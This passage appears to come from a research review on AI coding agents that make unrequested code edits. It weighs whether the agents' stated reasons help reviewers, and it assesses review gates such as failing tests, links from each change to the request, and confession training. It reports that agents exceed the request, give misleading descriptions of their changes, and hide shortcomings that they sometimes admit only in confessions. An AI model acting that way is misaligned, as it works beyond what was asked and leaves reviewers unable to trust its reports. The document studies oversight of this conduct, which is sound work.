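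Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap may overstate how well reviewers catch false descriptions, because GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and projects accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rate was about 62% for flagged pull requests and just over 80% for the rest. Some of the flagged work may also have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty patches and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

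Agents may find it harder to describe a large change than a small one. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents described individual steps better than people did, but people wrote better summaries of whole pull requests. A summary of many steps could easily omit an unrequested edit.

Complete descriptions can still contain errors. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Claude models told a user while building a 21,000-line program. The models' responses were accurate 94.3% of the time when reporting or verifying a fact, 89.3% when diagnosing the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when proposing a design fix. A reason for an unrequested change is usually more like a diagnosis or a design proposal than a report of fact. The figures come from a single project, so their ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

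### When a reason helps

There is a good case for letting agents explain their changes, because a patch shows what changed but often not why. Without an explanation, a reviewer might reject a wider fix because of its size, even when it is correct.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) studied 80,000 pull requests and found that developers value a stated purpose and an explanation of the code, because these preserve the reasons for a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people said that AI-written changes were harder to approve than human ones. About 30% of them cited unclear intent or reasoning, or doubts about whether the person submitting the change understood it. Removing explanations would make that problem worse.

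Reasons can improve a reviewer's overall accuracy if most changes are needed. Suppose the average rejection rates from the image experiment applied to code, and 65% of changes were needed. Without reasons, the reviewer would make the right decision 64.7% of the time. With reasons, this would rise to 67.2%, because the reviewer would reject fewer needed changes. But unneeded changes that the reviewer accepted would also rise, from 20.2% to 24.6% of all submissions. At these rates, reasons improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of changes are needed. Whether they help on balance depends on how much harm accepting an unneeded change does compared with rejecting a needed one.

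A reason is worth much more if the reviewer can verify it. A reviewer can look up whether "the export job passes empty rows to this function" is true, whereas "this makes the function more robust" fits almost any added check. If 90% of needed changes and only 15% of unneeded ones had a reason that held up when verified (invented numbers), needed changes would be six times as likely as unneeded ones to have such a reason. Finding one would then raise the reviewer's confidence that a change is needed from 65% to about 92%.

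A justification that passes review may not be the reason the model made the change. That may not matter for deciding whether to merge the code, but it matters more if the team wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

### What a gate can ask for instead

Asking a model to keep existing code reduces the number of unneeded changes that reach a reviewer, but some will still get through. A review gate can require stronger evidence than the model's stated reason for a change, and researchers have tested three such options, at least in part.

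The first is a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents wrote such tests, and filtering patches with them substantially raised the share that were correct. In FixedBench, the code already contained the fix, so no valid test of this kind could exist for the reported bug. Requiring one should therefore block edits that claim to fix that bug.

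A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows that a change does something, but the gate still has to compare the test with the request. Most of the needless edits in FixedBench fixed a similar problem that the report had not mentioned, and an agent could write such a test for that problem. Similarly, a test that gives a function a missing value may crash the old version and pass on the new one, even if nobody asked the function to handle missing values.

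The closest experiment on agents is FixedBench's comparison of prompts, in which reproducing the bug first helped only when the prompt also allowed the agent to change nothing. It tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, whose parameter counts are not public. Agents that correctly left the code alone added a test more often than agents that made needless edits (69.2% against 41.4%), so asking for a test may also give an agent something useful to do instead of editing.

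Another option is to make the agent link each changed line to a part of the request. A program can check that every changed line has a link, which would expose omissions like those Gong and colleagues found in descriptions. A person or a model in a fresh session would still have to check that the links make sense.

Two earlier results suggest that the links achieve little if only the author checks them. Most of the unneeded code remained after the audit by Goel and colleagues, and in the tool-call tests by Zhang and colleagues, the written justifications helped much less than the instruction to drop calls. Neither result shows whether the method works better with larger models.

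A review gate can also require the agent to report what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that reasons before answering to follow its main answer with a *confession*, a separate report of where the answer fell short of the instructions. During training, the confession was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

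A confession that a change was unneeded could be more informative than a reason for making it, because a model has less cause to confess when the change is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 65% of changes are needed and that the model confesses to 60% of the unneeded ones and wrongly to 5% of the needed ones. A confession would then lower the reviewer's confidence that a change was needed from 65% to about 13%, and no confession would raise it to about 82%, compared with 67% for the convincing reason in the first example.

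Those rates may be optimistic for over-editing, which Joglekar and colleagues did not test. A model can only confess to something it recognizes as a fault, and it may regard an extra input check as good practice. The FixedBench runs in which Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the fix and edited anyway are the most likely to produce a useful confession, but they were only about a quarter of its runs with needless edits. In the others, the agent may not have known it had anything to confess. Joglekar and colleagues also tested only one model, of undisclosed size, so their experiment can't show whether larger models confess more honestly.
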